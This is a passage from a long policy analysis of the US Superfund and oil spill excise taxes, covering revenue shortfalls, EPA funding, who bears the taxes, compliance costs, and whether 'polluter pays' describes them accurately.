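The funding shortage continued after 2013. The Public Interest Network (2022), a campaign group, counted 14 new cleanups in 2021, compared with 91 in 1999, and 37 construction projects waiting for funding in fiscal 2021. These figures do not readily show how much of the drop in cleanups was due to the shortage, because the sites in 2021 were different from those in 1999.

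The most likely explanation is that lower funding slowed the work, and that losing the taxes made Congress more willing to lower it. After 2003, Congress had to weigh spending on orphan sites more directly against the rest of the federal budget. Nobody has shown how large this effect was. Even the 1999 program might have been too small, and in 2010 GAO reported that the EPA's expected costs for existing sites exceeded its funding. The EPA had found that people were exposed to unacceptable levels of contamination at 75 of the 1,111 nonfederal sites then on the list.

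### Forecasts and receipts after the return

The revived Superfund taxes raised much less than the government had expected, at least at first. The EPA spends each year's receipts in the following fiscal year, and the table shows the amounts available to it.

| Fiscal year of use | Feedstock tax, forecast | Feedstock tax, later figure | Petroleum tax, forecast | Petroleum tax, later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
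| 2024 | $1,690 million | $473 million | $858 million | $732 million |
| 2025 | $1,150 million | $557 million | $1,020 million | $905 million |

The 2024 figures and 2025 forecasts come from the Congressional Research Service, and the later 2024 figures are revised estimates. The EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026), the agency's detailed budget request, gives the 2025 results.

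Nearly all of the first shortfall came from chemicals. The chemical feedstock tax raised 28 percent of its forecast revenue, while the petroleum tax raised 85 percent. The petroleum tax also had less time to raise money, since it began in January 2023 and the money for 2024 was probably collected by the end of September 2023.

Revenue from the oil tax is easier to forecast than revenue from the chemical feedstock tax. The government already collects good statistics on how many barrels refineries receive, and every barrel is taxed at the same rate. To forecast the feedstock tax, it has to estimate sales of 42 chemicals taxed at many different rates, subtract exports, and then guess what went into a long list of imported products.

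Companies also had to work out what they owed before the rules were clear. The tax took effect in July 2022, but the IRS did not propose detailed regulations until March 2023, according to *IRS clarifies key rules for Superfund chemical taxes* (2023), a guide from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The proposal covered basic matters such as who counts as an importer. The IRS also waived penalties for late deposits through the end of 2023, though companies still owed the tax.

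Confusion might explain some of the shortfall in the first year. It is a weaker explanation for the second year, when receipts were still less than half of the forecast, so the forecasts were probably much too high. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration could help settle this by checking how many companies pay what they owe, but it does not appear to have published an audit of the revived taxes.

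The forecasts have since improved. The Treasury expected $1.59 billion from both taxes for the EPA to use in fiscal 2026, and the certified total came to about $1.61 billion. Quarterly receipts in fiscal 2025 ranged from $339 million to $484 million, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, which reproduces federal budget documents. The White House's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, gives a slightly lower total of $1.56 billion for the same year, apparently because it counts receipts differently.

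The Treasury forecast receipts of $1.71 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The final figure will probably come in early 2027, since the Treasury certified the previous two years' receipts in February.

### How the EPA uses the money

Much of the new tax money has replaced money that Congress used to appropriate. In the years before the taxes returned, the Superfund's annual appropriation was about $1.2 billion. For fiscal 2026 it was $283 million, and the EPA had another $1.61 billion in tax receipts. Roughly $900 million of those receipts therefore replaced appropriations, and the other $700 million or so increased total funding.

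Even that total, $1.89 billion, is less than the program had in 1999, when its appropriation was just under $2.5 billion in 2021 dollars, according to the Public Interest Network. The 1999 figure would be higher in today's dollars. The comparison leaves out a one-time $3.5 billion that Congress gave the Superfund from general revenue in the infrastructure law to increase cleanup work while the feedstock tax got started.

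The EPA moved its long-term cleanup program from annual appropriations to tax receipts in fiscal 2026, and its budget shows no annual appropriation for the main Superfund enforcement program either. The agency put more than $1 billion of the receipts available in fiscal 2025 into long-term cleanup and about $217 million into enforcement. Enforcement helps make responsible parties do cleanups themselves, which leaves more tax money for orphan sites.

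This arrangement protects cleanup from annual fights over appropriations but makes the program more dependent on the taxes. Taxes on chemicals supply a little over 40 percent of the expected receipts. If the feedstock tax expires at the end of 2031, Congress will have to replace that money or the EPA will have to do less, whereas when the taxes lapsed in 1995 the agency had years of savings to soften the loss.

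The Superfund held about $11.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, but most of this already had a use. The White House lists about $4.3 billion owed on existing commitments, and another $3.7 billion was in special accounts, which hold settlement money for particular sites. According to OpenOMB's *State and Tribal Assistance Grants and 3 other accounts*, the EPA had also not yet committed about $1.2 billion of excise tax money, apparently as of October 1, 2025. Some of that may be waiting for projects that take years to design and build.

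### Borrowing against future taxes

The Inflation Reduction Act also lets the Superfund borrow from the Treasury's general fund through repayable advances, which it must pay back with interest by the end of 2032. If the EPA borrowed $500 million to start cleanups in 2027, for example, repaying the loan would take more than $500 million of the Superfund's income over the next five years.

The Congressional Research Service points out that advances change when the money is available without increasing the total. They could still be worthwhile if contamination is spreading, because a cleanup in 2027 may cost less than the same cleanup in 2031. The $3.5 billion from the infrastructure law reduced the need to borrow, and the table of Superfund income in the president's fiscal 2027 budget has no separate line for advances.

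The repayment deadline falls a year after the feedstock tax expires. Unless Congress extends that tax, the Superfund petroleum tax will be the only one left in 2032 to help pay off any remaining loans.

### The oil taxes in 2026

Congress does not appear to have renewed the oil spill tax by early December 2026. It last extended the tax for five years in a December 2020 spending law. In the 2023–2024 Congress, members introduced two bills to raise the rate to 10 cents and remove the end date, but neither became law. KPMG's *"Oil spill tax" imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026) notes that Congress has revived the tax after earlier lapses and could do so again.

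One argument against renewing the tax is that the fund is already large. It held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than its recent annual spending. It will also receive $76 million a year through 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon settlement. Together, the interest and settlement provide $438 million a year without any tax. Very large spills in American waters are rare, and opponents can reasonably ask why oil companies and their customers should keep paying into a fund that already covers its ordinary costs.

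The fund's interest income could fall. Interest of $362 million is a return of about 3.8 percent on a balance of $9.6 billion. If interest rates fell to 1 percent, the fund would earn only $96 million. With inflation of 3 percent a year, a balance that stayed at $9.6 billion for ten years would then buy about as much as $7.1 billion buys today.

Supporters of the tax mainly worry about a rare disaster that could use up much of the fund. A December 2025 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called the expiry a tax break for the oil industry and warned of another Exxon Valdez or Deepwater Horizon. Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* applies the argument to the Great Lakes, where the Line 5 pipeline carries more than 540,000 barrels of petroleum products a day. Its title is misleading, because the tax expired but the fund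 still exists and can pay for a spill.

Another argument for renewal is fairness. Most of the fund's balance came from taxes on oil that reached refineries between 2006 and 2025. A company that began importing oil in 2026 has paid nothing toward that balance, but the fund would still pay for an emergency response if the company's oil spilled.

The fund can cover its ordinary spending without the tax for now. The case for bringing the tax back depends on how much the country wants to save for a disaster, and a few years without it would matter little unless a disaster came soon. Each year of delay costs the fund roughly $500 million in tax revenue, or about 5 percent of its balance.

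High fuel prices have made 2026 a bad year to ask for a tax on oil. In September, members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, tried to force a vote on suspending the federal taxes on motor fuel. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Gas Tax Holiday Bill on Ice Despite House Rule Fracas* that the attempt failed, and links it to a rise in gasoline prices caused by war. Motor fuel taxes are separate from the taxes that pay for cleanups, but high fuel prices would also make it awkward for members of Congress to vote for 9 cents more on every barrel.

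Some senators want to end the Superfund petroleum tax as well. In February 2026, John Barrasso, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced a bill that would end it after December 31, 2025. According to BillTrack50's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026), the bill has ten sponsors and would also change how and when the Superfund repays any advances. It went to committee the day he introduced it.

The bill would remove more than half of the Superfund's expected tax income. Because the feedstock tax is due to end in 2031, the fund would have no tax income from 2032 unless Congress acted again. The tax the bill would end comes to about 0.4 cents a gallon. Even if drivers bear all of it, ending it would save them only about 6 cents on a 15-gallon tank.

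## Who bears the taxes, and whether polluters pay

Only a few hundred companies send in the cleanup taxes. In *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*, Fullerton (1996) counted 341 companies that paid the Superfund petroleum tax in 1992, 312 that paid the oil spill tax, 452 that paid the feedstock tax on domestic and imported chemicals, and 138 that paid the matching tax on imported substances. The petroleum counts may include some companies twice, because Fullerton added those that owed tax on domestic oil to those that owed it on imports.

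A few of these companies pay much of the total. According to IRS statistics, five companies owed $382 million between April 1981 and September 1985, almost a third of the tax, and the top 14 owed more than half. Congress then raised the petroleum rate more than tenfold, but the top five still owed over 30 percent in 1987, according to the IRS. Many oil companies have merged since then, so the tax has probably not become much less concentrated.

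Most of the feedstock tax's revenue also comes from a few products. Industrial Economics' *Economic Impacts of Superfund Taxes* (1994), a consulting firm's study for the EPA, found that ethylene, propylene, xylene, benzene and chlorine accounted for over 80 percent of the revenue between 1987 and 1991. Ethylene alone accounted for about a third. Over the same five years, the tax on mercury raised about $110,000 and the tax on arsenic about $6,000.

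Under the 1980 act, Congress planned to raise 85 percent of the money from chemicals and 15 percent from oil. After the 1986 amendments, oil supplied about 45 percent, chemicals 20 percent, and the tax on corporate income 35 percent. Chemical companies were paying about as much as before, but their share fell because the total had roughly quadrupled.

### How a company passes on a tax

How much of a tax a company can pass on to its customers depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production falls when the price sellers receive after tax drops by 1 percent.

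Suppose a chemical sells for $1,000 a ton and the government adds a tax of $10 a ton. The elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 2. Buyers pay $8 more and sellers keep $2 less. The $8 increase is 0.8 percent of the price, so purchases fall by 0.4 percent. The $2 decrease is 0.2 percent, so production also falls by 0.4 percent, and the market balances.

The general formula is:

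buyers' share of the tax = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

In the example, buyers bear 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent, of the tax. If they could easily switch to an untaxed foreign supplier, the elasticity of demand for the American chemical might be 8 instead of 0.5. Buyers would then bear only 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent, and the American producer would lose $8 a ton.

Buyers usually bear more of a tax in the long run. An existing chemical plant may keep running at a slightly lower profit, but investors will not build a new one unless the price of its products covers all its costs, including the tax.

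Industrial Economics expected customers to bear most of the petroleum and feedstock taxes, because people do not cut back much on oil or basic chemicals when prices rise a little. It estimated the largest likely price increase from each tax by dividing the tax by the product's price, not by measuring actual price changes. For crude oil, this estimate was no more than 0.06 percent before 1987 and between 0.48 and 0.90 percent from 1987 to 1992.

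For most of the chemicals with price data, the tax was less than 2 percent of the price. The tax per ton is fixed, so the percentage rises when prices fall. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, for example, the tax on butane reached 3.5 percent of its price. The tax on xylene, which then had a higher rate than the others, was 4.3 percent of its price in 1991.

### When the producer has to absorb it

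Crude oil sells at a world price, so an American refinery that owes a tax of 18 cents a barrel cannot expect a Saudi exporter to lower its price by 18 cents. The exporter can sell to a refinery in India instead. The American refinery can probably pass the tax on to American drivers, because competing refineries owe the same tax on their crude and importers owe it on their gasoline. A refinery that uses untaxed oil-sands crude can charge the same price for gasoline and keep the money its competitors pay in tax.

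The tax is harder to pass on to buyers when the product is exported. A Texas refinery owes the tax when crude arrives, even if it later sells the diesel in Mexico. There it competes with refineries that never paid the American tax, so it probably has to absorb the cost. Foreign buyers of Trafigura's crude also had no reason to pay an extra 8 or 9 cents a barrel for American oil, so the $4.2 million most likely came out of Trafigura's profits or the price it paid to drillers.

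The export exemption and the matching tax on imports give chemical companies more protection. But the matching tax did not begin until 1989, so for most of the 1980s American plastics makers competed with foreign plastics that carried no Superfund tax. Finished goods from abroad, such as buckets, still generally arrive untaxed, while American bucket makers pay a little more for their plastic because of the tax.

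The chemical industry has argued that foreign competition would prevent it from passing on the revived feedstock tax. Shaw's *Return of Superfund Excise Taxes Will Burden US Companies, Experts Say* describes a July 2021 paper in which researchers at the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, predicted that the tax would cost American chemical companies over $1.2 billion a year. They thought companies were unlikely to recover this from customers "in a globally competitive environment," and warned of plant closures and lost jobs.

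That forecast was too high. The receipts available for fiscal 2024 and 2025 were each less than half the predicted cost, so the council would have been wrong even if chemical companies had borne the entire tax. According to Shaw, the researchers also expected companies to pass higher costs on to customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they could not. Bloomberg Law's *The Superfund Tax on Chemicals Is an Oldie but Not a Goodie* assumed that the cost would reach buyers further down the supply chain, many of whom would not expect it.

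Nobody appears to have published a study measuring who has borne the taxes since 2022. Measuring this for oil would be difficult, because the price of a barrel often moves by more than 18 cents in a day. The feedstock tax might be easier to study, since a researcher could compare heavily taxed chemicals with lightly taxed ones before and after July 2022. But energy prices were volatile that summer after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and this affected some chemicals much more than others.

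### Following the cost through the economy

A refinery's customers include trucking companies, which have customers of their own. Fullerton traced the cost of the taxes along these chains with an input-output model, a set of equations for how much each industry buys from every other.

Suppose crude oil makes up 70 percent of a refinery's costs, fuel makes up 20 percent of a trucking company's costs, and trucking makes up 5 percent of a grocer's costs. A 1 percent tax on crude raises the price of fuel by 0.7 percent. This raises the price of trucking by 0.14 percent and the price of groceries by 0.007 percent.

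In reality the chains form loops, because refineries also hire trucks. Fullerton therefore solved for all the prices at once, using an equation like this for each industry *j*:

*p<sub>j</sub>* = Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>*(1 + *t<sub>i</sub>*)*p<sub>i</sub>* + *v<sub>j</sub>*

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the price of the industry's product, *a<sub>ij</sub>* is how much of input *i* it needs to make one unit, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the tax rate on that input. The last term, *v<sub>j</sub>*, covers wages, profits and other payments to labor and capital. The price equals the cost of everything that goes into the product, including the taxes.

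Fullerton took the Commerce Department's figures for 479 industries, combined the industries into 41, and adjusted the figures to 1990. Nine of the 41 products carried a tax. Besides the cleanup taxes, the model covered the other main federal taxes with some connection to the environment, including those on gasoline, coal, tires, air travel, ozone-depleting chemicals, and pistols, whose tax funds wildlife restoration.

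All 41 prices rose, 39 of them by less than 1 percent. The largest increase was 2.2 percent. The table gives examples.

| Product | Tax on the product (%) | Price increase from taxes on its inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refined petroleum | 6.94 | 1.08 |
| Coal | 2.53 | 0.57 |
| Transportation | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Organic chemicals | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Inorganic chemicals | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Other petroleum products | None | 2.20 |
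| Treated wood | None | 0.52 |
| Farm products | None | 0.28 |
| Real estate | None | 0.05 |

Farm products became more expensive partly because farmers use fertilizer made from taxed chemicals. Fullerton compared the spreading of the burden to "mowing the tall weeds down to grass" and concluded that Congress cannot make a particular industry bear a tax. If everyone ends up paying, a small increase in income taxes would raise the same money with less paperwork.

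The burden is less even than the price increases in the table suggest, because they leave out the tax on the product itself. Someone who buys refined petroleum pays for the 1.08 percent increase and then the 6.94 percent tax, or about 8 percent in total. Fullerton did the same calculation for transportation and got 2.13 percent. Drivers therefore bore much more of these taxes than people who spent their money on rent.

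Most of the 8 percent came from taxes that don't support the cleanup funds. Federal taxes on gasoline and diesel, which mainly pay for highways, raised almost $19 billion in 1992, while the excise taxes for the Superfund and the oil fund raised about $1.1 billion. A model of the cleanup taxes alone would have produced much smaller increases.

Fullerton also assumed that companies pass on the whole tax. In the model, industries are competitive, costs per unit do not change with output, and neither wages nor the return on capital can fall, so prices have to rise by the full increase in costs. The model is useful for finding which customers pay if companies pass on the tax, but it is not evidence that they do. Fullerton acknowledged that a monopolist would raise its price by less than the tax.

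Fullerton also assumed that foreign goods are imperfect substitutes for American ones, so a company that raises its prices slightly loses only some of its customers. He gave the example of cars, since a Ford is not the same as a Volvo. The assumption is much less convincing for benzene, which is the same chemical wherever it is made, though the tax on imports reduces the problem.

Full pass-through of the tax to buyers is still a reasonable guess for most of the revenue. Oil supplied more than 60 percent of the excise tax receipts available to the Superfund in fiscal 2025, and most competing sellers of fuel in the American market owe the same tax. The guess is weaker for exported fuel and for chemicals that compete with untaxed imports.

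If American households bore all of the roughly $1.61 billion available in fiscal 2026, the average household would pay about $12 a year. Poorer households would probably pay a larger share of their income than richer ones, because they tend to spend more of it on fuel and other goods. An increase in income taxes would not have the same effect, so Congress's choice between excise and income taxes matters somewhat, even if both spread the cost across the whole economy.

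### The cost of the paperwork

A company takes about as long to calculate what it owes at a rate of 1 percent as at 30 percent, so small taxes tend to have high compliance costs for each dollar they raise. Fullerton cites Britain's value-added tax. After the rate rose from 8 to 15 percent in 1979, the government's collection costs fell from 2 percent of the revenue to 1 percent, mainly because of the higher rate.

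Fullerton reports that 12,199 companies paid the Superfund's old tax on corporate income in 1990. Of these, 8,584 did not owe the alternative minimum tax, a separate tax on nearly the same measure of income, so without the Superfund tax they might have been able to skip the detailed income calculation. Among those 8,584 companies, 1,952 had assets of more than $250 million.

A survey of large corporations found that owing the alternative minimum tax added about $265,000, or 16.9 percent, to the average company's tax compliance costs of $1.57 million. Fullerton applied this amount to each of the 1,952 large companies and got a total of $518 million, about as much as the tax raised.

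Fullerton called the estimate conservative because it ignored the costs of more than 10,000 other companies, but it may still be too high. All but three of the 365 companies in the survey were already calculating whether they owed the alternative minimum tax, so much of the extra $265,000 probably went on reducing what they owed. That is worth doing for a tax of 20 percent but hardly for one of 0.12 percent. According to the figures in Industrial Economics, 3,131 large companies paid about $457 million of the 0.12 percent tax that year, an average of about $146,000 each, so few would have spent $265,000 to reduce it. Industrial Economics thought that the tax added very little work because companies already reported the necessary data.

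The estimate also does not cover the taxes that exist today. Fullerton thought the petroleum tax was simple, and with average payments of $1.6 million per company, he expected compliance costs to be far lower than the revenue. The feedstock tax had more exemptions, but the IRS estimated that an average company would need only about 37 hours for records and forms. Even if a company spent that much time every quarter at $100 an hour, it would cost about $15,000 a year, compared with an average tax payment of $558,000.

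The tax on imported substances was much worse. It raised only $16.5 million in 1992, and by the mid-1990s it had 127 different rates. Fullerton thought that its complexity, including the constant petitions to extend the list of taxed substances, outweighed any benefit to the budget or to American competitiveness.

The tax's revival in 2022 brought new costs, because many companies no longer employed anyone who remembered the old tax. Some rules are awkward. For example, butane and methane become taxable only when somebody first uses them for something other than fuel, so a customer that buys methane to make methanol may owe the tax instead of the seller. Shaw reports that the accounting firm Deloitte advised companies to automate their calculations but warned that some of the necessary data might not exist.

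Bringing back the oil spill tax would add almost no paperwork. KPMG (2023) notes that it applies to the same products and transactions as the Superfund petroleum tax and uses the same forms. A refinery would only have to multiply the same number of barrels by 27 cents instead of 18.

### Charging those who benefited

If customers bear the taxes, supporters could argue that this is fair. *Environmental Costs Paid by the Polluter or the Beneficiary?* (Fullerton and Tsang 1993) proposes a "beneficiary pays" principle. A chemical company that dumped its waste in a field in 1950 saved money, and competition would have forced it to pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Those customers therefore gained from the dumping. Most of today's shareholders did not, because they bought their shares long afterward.

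The Superfund taxes did badly by that standard. Using an input-output model, Fullerton and Tsang found that the taxes raised prices by only a small fraction of the increase needed to cover the full cost of controlling hazardous waste. The taxes also failed to raise the prices of the goods associated with the most pollution.

Doubling the feedstock rates in 2022 cannot have shifted much of the tax burden toward the dirtiest products, because every rate rose by the same proportion.

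The principle has its own problems. Fullerton later pointed out that the people who pay higher prices today may not be the ones who enjoyed low prices in the past. A 25-year-old who fills up a car in 2026, for example, gained little from cheap waste disposal in 1950. According to Industrial Economics, a 1992 article from the Risk Management Roundtable argued that poor waste management also raised pay for workers and suppliers and profits for the polluters.

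The case against charging shareholders is also fairly weak. Anyone who bought shares in a chemical company after 1980 could have known that it might face large cleanup bills, and probably paid less for the shares as a result. People who owned shares when Congress created the liability took much of the loss, though many of them had not owned shares in 1950 either.

The Obama administration used the benefit argument when it asked Congress to bring back the taxes in 2010. The EPA's administrator, Lisa Jackson, wrote that they would make those who "benefit from the manufacture or sale" of common contaminants contribute to the cleanup. According to EBI's *EPA seeks reinstatement of Superfund taxes* (2010), Jackson expected the taxes to raise $18.9 billion over ten years, and the petrochemical industry accused the agency of exploiting public anger about the Deepwater Horizon spill. Both companies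 and their customers benefit when a chemical is made and sold, so the argument doesn't settle who should bear the cost.

### The polluter-pays claim

Campaigners usually make a simpler argument. In *On April 17th Taxpayers Will Pay To Clean Up After Polluters*, PIRG, a federation of consumer and environmental groups, calls the taxes "polluter pays fees" and says bringing them back would shift the cost of cleanup from taxpayers to the industries associated with contamination.

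"Polluter pays" can mean that a company should face a price for each unit of pollution, so that it pollutes less. It can also mean that those responsible for past pollution should pay for the cleanup. The campaigners' claim is mainly about fairness, and for it to be right, four things need to be true:

- the companies that pay the taxes belong to the group that caused the contamination;
- they bear the cost themselves;
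- their shares of the tax roughly match their shares of the contamination;
- they do not pay twice, once through the tax and again through liability.

In the commentary *Reinstating the Superfund Taxes*, Probst, a longtime researcher on the program, writes that the reality is "a little more complicated" than the slogan that polluters pay. Probst also says the EPA unequivocally needs more money for cleanups, so someone can doubt the slogan and still support the taxes.

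### Whether the payers caused the contamination

Nearly all the waste at hazardous waste sites appears to have come from substances that Congress chose to tax. According to Fullerton, a survey of the sites for the 1980 act attributed 65 percent of their contents to petrochemicals, 20 percent to inorganic chemicals and 15 percent to petroleum.

The company that makes a chemical often doesn't dump the waste. Much of the contamination came from manufacturing by-products, which depend on how the customer uses the chemical. For example, a chlorine maker owes the tax even when the toxic waste is left by a factory that bought the chlorine. The factory doesn't owe the tax, though it may pay a little more for its chlorine.

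Mines are among the most expensive sites for the Superfund to clean up, but their pollution can go untaxed. The feedstock tax applies to a listed metal only once it has been refined into the form in which it is sold, and Industrial Economics notes that ores are exempt, apart from chromite. A mine's waste rock can therefore leak arsenic into a river without anyone owing tax on that arsenic.

Cities have also contributed to the pollution, since many contaminated landfills took household garbage along with industrial waste. When Congress considered exempting local governments from liability in the early 1990s, oil companies complained that this would make their own share of the burden even more unfair.

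Fullerton points out that even when a company that dumped waste still exists, the managers who chose to dump it have left and many of the shareholders have sold their shares. A company that started making chemicals in 2015 pays the same tax rate as one that has made them since 1920.

### Whether the payers bear the cost

If Fullerton's assumption that companies pass the taxes on to customers is roughly right, the claim that polluters pay is mostly wrong, because most of the money comes from people who buy fuel and manufactured goods. Some of the customers are companies that did pollute, such as chemical plants that buy taxed ingredients, but they can raise their prices too.

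Supporters can therefore argue that the tax falls on a group that includes many polluters, if oil companies bear it, or many beneficiaries, if drivers do, but they cannot make both arguments about the same dollar. Similarly, the industry cannot consistently argue that it passes the tax on to customers and that the same tax is a heavy burden on its profits.

In *Footing the Bill for Superfund Cleanups* (2010, first published in 1995), Probst, Fullerton and colleagues described a "poor understanding" of who was actually bearing the program's costs. That understanding has not improved much since, at least for the taxes.

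### Whether the shares match

Congress originally divided the taxes to match the 1980 survey of waste sites, but large increases in the petroleum rate later meant that the division no longer matched. The table compares the survey with each group's share of excise tax revenue, excluding the former tax on corporate income.

| | Share of contamination in the 1980 survey | Share of excise taxes, 1987–1991 | Share of excise taxes available in fiscal 2025 |
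|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 15% | 69% | 62% |
| Chemicals | 85% | 31% | 38% |

The oil industry has complained for decades that its share of Superfund taxes exceeds its share of the contamination. In Senate testimony supporting a bill to pay for the Superfund out of general revenue, the American Petroleum Institute cited an EPA estimate that petroleum businesses were responsible for less than 10 percent of the contamination at Superfund sites, and said these businesses had paid over 50 percent of the taxes.

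The 50 percent figure is plausible. The petroleum tax raised about 45 percent of the total between 1987 and 1991, and, judging by Industrial Economics' figures, petroleum companies' share of the corporate income tax added about 3 percent more. Many oil companies also made petrochemicals and owed feedstock tax on them.

Most petrochemicals come from oil or natural gas, so counting them as oil would make the shares look fairer. But most crude oil becomes fuel, and a refinery that makes only gasoline owes the same tax per barrel as one that supplies a chemical plant. Congress seems to have raised the petroleum rate because it needed more money and taxing oil was an easy way to raise it.

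Taxpayers and polluters are no better matched within the chemical industry. In *A Toxic Recipe for Bigger Government*, FreedomWorks objected that companies owed the tax "regardless of their environmental record" and that this was hardly a way to make polluters pay. The group campaigned for lower taxes, but it was right about how the tax works.

### Whether companies pay twice

According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the main objections to the taxes is that companies that clean up their own contamination also help pay to clean up contamination caused by others. Suppose a chemical company spends $10 million cleaning up its own dump and pays $2 million in feedstock tax, while a competitor goes bankrupt and leaves a $10 million cleanup to the Superfund. The surviving company has paid $12 million, although its own contamination cost only $10 million to clean up.

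The first $10 million paid for the company's own dump and the $2 million went toward its competitor's, so the company did not quite pay twice for the same waste. The better complaint is that careful and solvent companies have to pay for the failures of others, which some have already done once through joint and several liability.

Liability rules make polluters clean up most Superfund sites, with or without the taxes. The Congressional Research Service (2007) cited EPA figures showing that responsible parties carried out the cleanup at more than 70 percent of the sites on the National Priorities List. At the other 30 percent or so, the agency could not find them or they could not afford to help. The argument over the taxes is mainly about who should pay for these sites instead.

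Supporters reply that companies that go bankrupt will at least have paid some tax first. If the bankrupt company in the example had paid $2 million in tax over the years, the public would be short $8 million instead of $10 million.

This is a good reason to collect money in advance, but the Superfund taxes are poorly targeted. The companies that pay the most are large oil and chemical producers, which can usually pay for their own cleanups. A small waste hauler or metal-plating shop is much more likely to go bankrupt and leave contamination behind, and it normally sends in no Superfund tax.

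## Why the rates do not follow each firm's risk

Congress could have tried to charge each firm, including the small waste haulers that the cleanup taxes don't cover, for the harm it was likely to cause. In the 1980s it considered a tax that came somewhat closer to this but decided against it.

### Four ways to set a charge

A government that wants an industry to pay for the harm it may do can set the rate in four main ways.

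| What the rate depends on | Example | How a firm can lower its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of units | Superfund petroleum tax, oil spill tax | Handle less oil |
| The hazard of the product | Tax on ozone-depleting chemicals | Make less, or switch to a safer product |
| The firm's past record | Japan's charge on sulfur dioxide | Improve its record |
| The firm's estimated future risk | An insurer's premium after inspecting a plant | Take precautions that the insurer can see |

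The feedstock tax has different rates for different chemicals, but the differences come mostly from rough estimates of waste and from price ceilings, so they are a poor guide to hazard. Every firm pays the same rate for a given chemical, whatever its own risk.

The tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which Congress passed in 1989, matches harm much more closely. Milne explains that the rate is a base amount multiplied by a factor for how much ozone each chemical destroys. In 2009 the base amount was $11.65 a pound, so the tax was $11.65 on a pound of CFC-11, which has a factor of 1, and $116.50 on a pound of Halon-1301, which has a factor of 10. A rate per pound can reflect the harm because most of these chemicals eventually escape into the air, whoever buys them, whereas the harm from a ton of chlorine depends much more on how the buyer handles it.

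Japan's charge depended partly on each company's record of emissions. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (1999), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax*, report that in 1992 companies paid 124 yen per cubic meter for sulfur dioxide they had emitted between 1982 and 1986, and between 95 and 860 yen, depending on the region, for what they had emitted in 1991. A company could reduce only the second part of the charge by polluting less.

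A firm's safety record is also a poor guide to its risk of a rare disaster. A plant with a 1-in-100 chance of a major accident each year has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without one. A plant that is ten times safer has a 98 percent chance, so the two will probably have identical records after 20 years.

### Output and precaution

A simple model shows the effects and limits of a flat tax. Suppose a company makes *q* tons of a chemical and spends *x* dollars per ton on precautions, such as inspections and better tanks. The chance of an accident per ton is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. An accident does *H* dollars of harm, but the company has only *A* dollars in assets, which is less than *H*, so a court can collect at most *A*. The government charges a flat tax of *t* dollars per ton.

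If *R*(*q*) is the company's revenue minus its ordinary production costs, its expected profit is:

*R*(*q*) − *q*[*x* + *p*(*x*)*A* + *t*]

The company chooses *x* to minimize the amount in brackets. Its spending on precautions does not change *t*, so *t* does not affect this choice. The company stops adding precautions when another dollar would reduce its expected liability, *p*(*x*)*A*, by less than a dollar. The best stopping point for society is when another dollar would reduce expected harm, *p*(*x*)*H*, by less than a dollar.

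The tax still raises the cost of each ton, so the company may produce fewer tons and have fewer accidents, but each ton is as dangerous as before.

Now suppose the government replaces the flat tax with a charge of *p*(*x*)(*H* − *A*) per ton, which is the expected harm that the company could not pay for. The amount in brackets becomes:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A* + *p*(*x*)(*H* − *A*) = *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

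The company now pays for the whole expected harm, so it has the right incentives for both precaution and output. But the government has to observe *x*, know how it changes the chance of an accident, and update the charge when the company's precautions change.

Suppose two plants each make a million tons a year. An accident at either would cause $120 million in harm, and each owner has $20 million, so $100 million would go unpaid.

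| | Careful plant | Careless plant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected unpaid harm each year | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Flat levy of 55 cents a ton | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Risk-rated charge | $100,000 | $1 million |

Both systems raise $1.1 million, equal to the total expected unpaid harm. But suppose the careless plant could become as safe as the other by spending $500,000 a year. This would reduce its expected liability by only $180,000 and leave the flat levy unchanged, so the owner would lose $320,000 a year. Under the risk-rated charge, the owner would save another $900,000 and come out $580,000 ahead.

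The flat tax also leaves the careless plant with a cost advantage. If the careful plant already spends that $500,000, its chemical costs 50 cents a ton more to make, and taxing both plants 55 cents a ton does not narrow that difference.

In this model, a cap on liability has the same effect as a lack of assets. An oil company worth $100 billion may act as though a spill could cost it only the amount of the cap. Exceptions to the cap, such as the one for gross negligence, reduce this problem.

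### How much a badly aimed tax loses

Fullerton and colleagues studied a similar problem for ordinary pollution. A tax on pollution leads companies to pollute less for each unit they make, for example by cleaning their exhaust gases, and it raises prices, so customers buy fewer units. Economists call these the substitution effect and the output effect. A tax on the industry's output has only the output effect. Fullerton and colleagues use the feedstock tax as an example, because a company cannot lower its tax by avoiding spills or adopting a cleaner process.

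One model describes an economy with a clean good, made with labor, and a dirty good, made with labor and emissions. Emissions that cost a company $1 to produce do 30 cents of damage. The best tax on them is 24 cents, less than the damage, because the model also includes a tax on wages, which already discourages work, and higher prices would discourage it further.

Emissions made up half the cost of the dirty good, so this tax would raise its price by 12 percent. If the government could not measure emissions, the best tax on the dirty good was also 12 percent. A cruder tax should raise the price by as much as the accurate one, even though one might expect it to have a lower rate. The Superfund rates would match this rule only by accident, because Congress set them to raise the amount of money it wanted.

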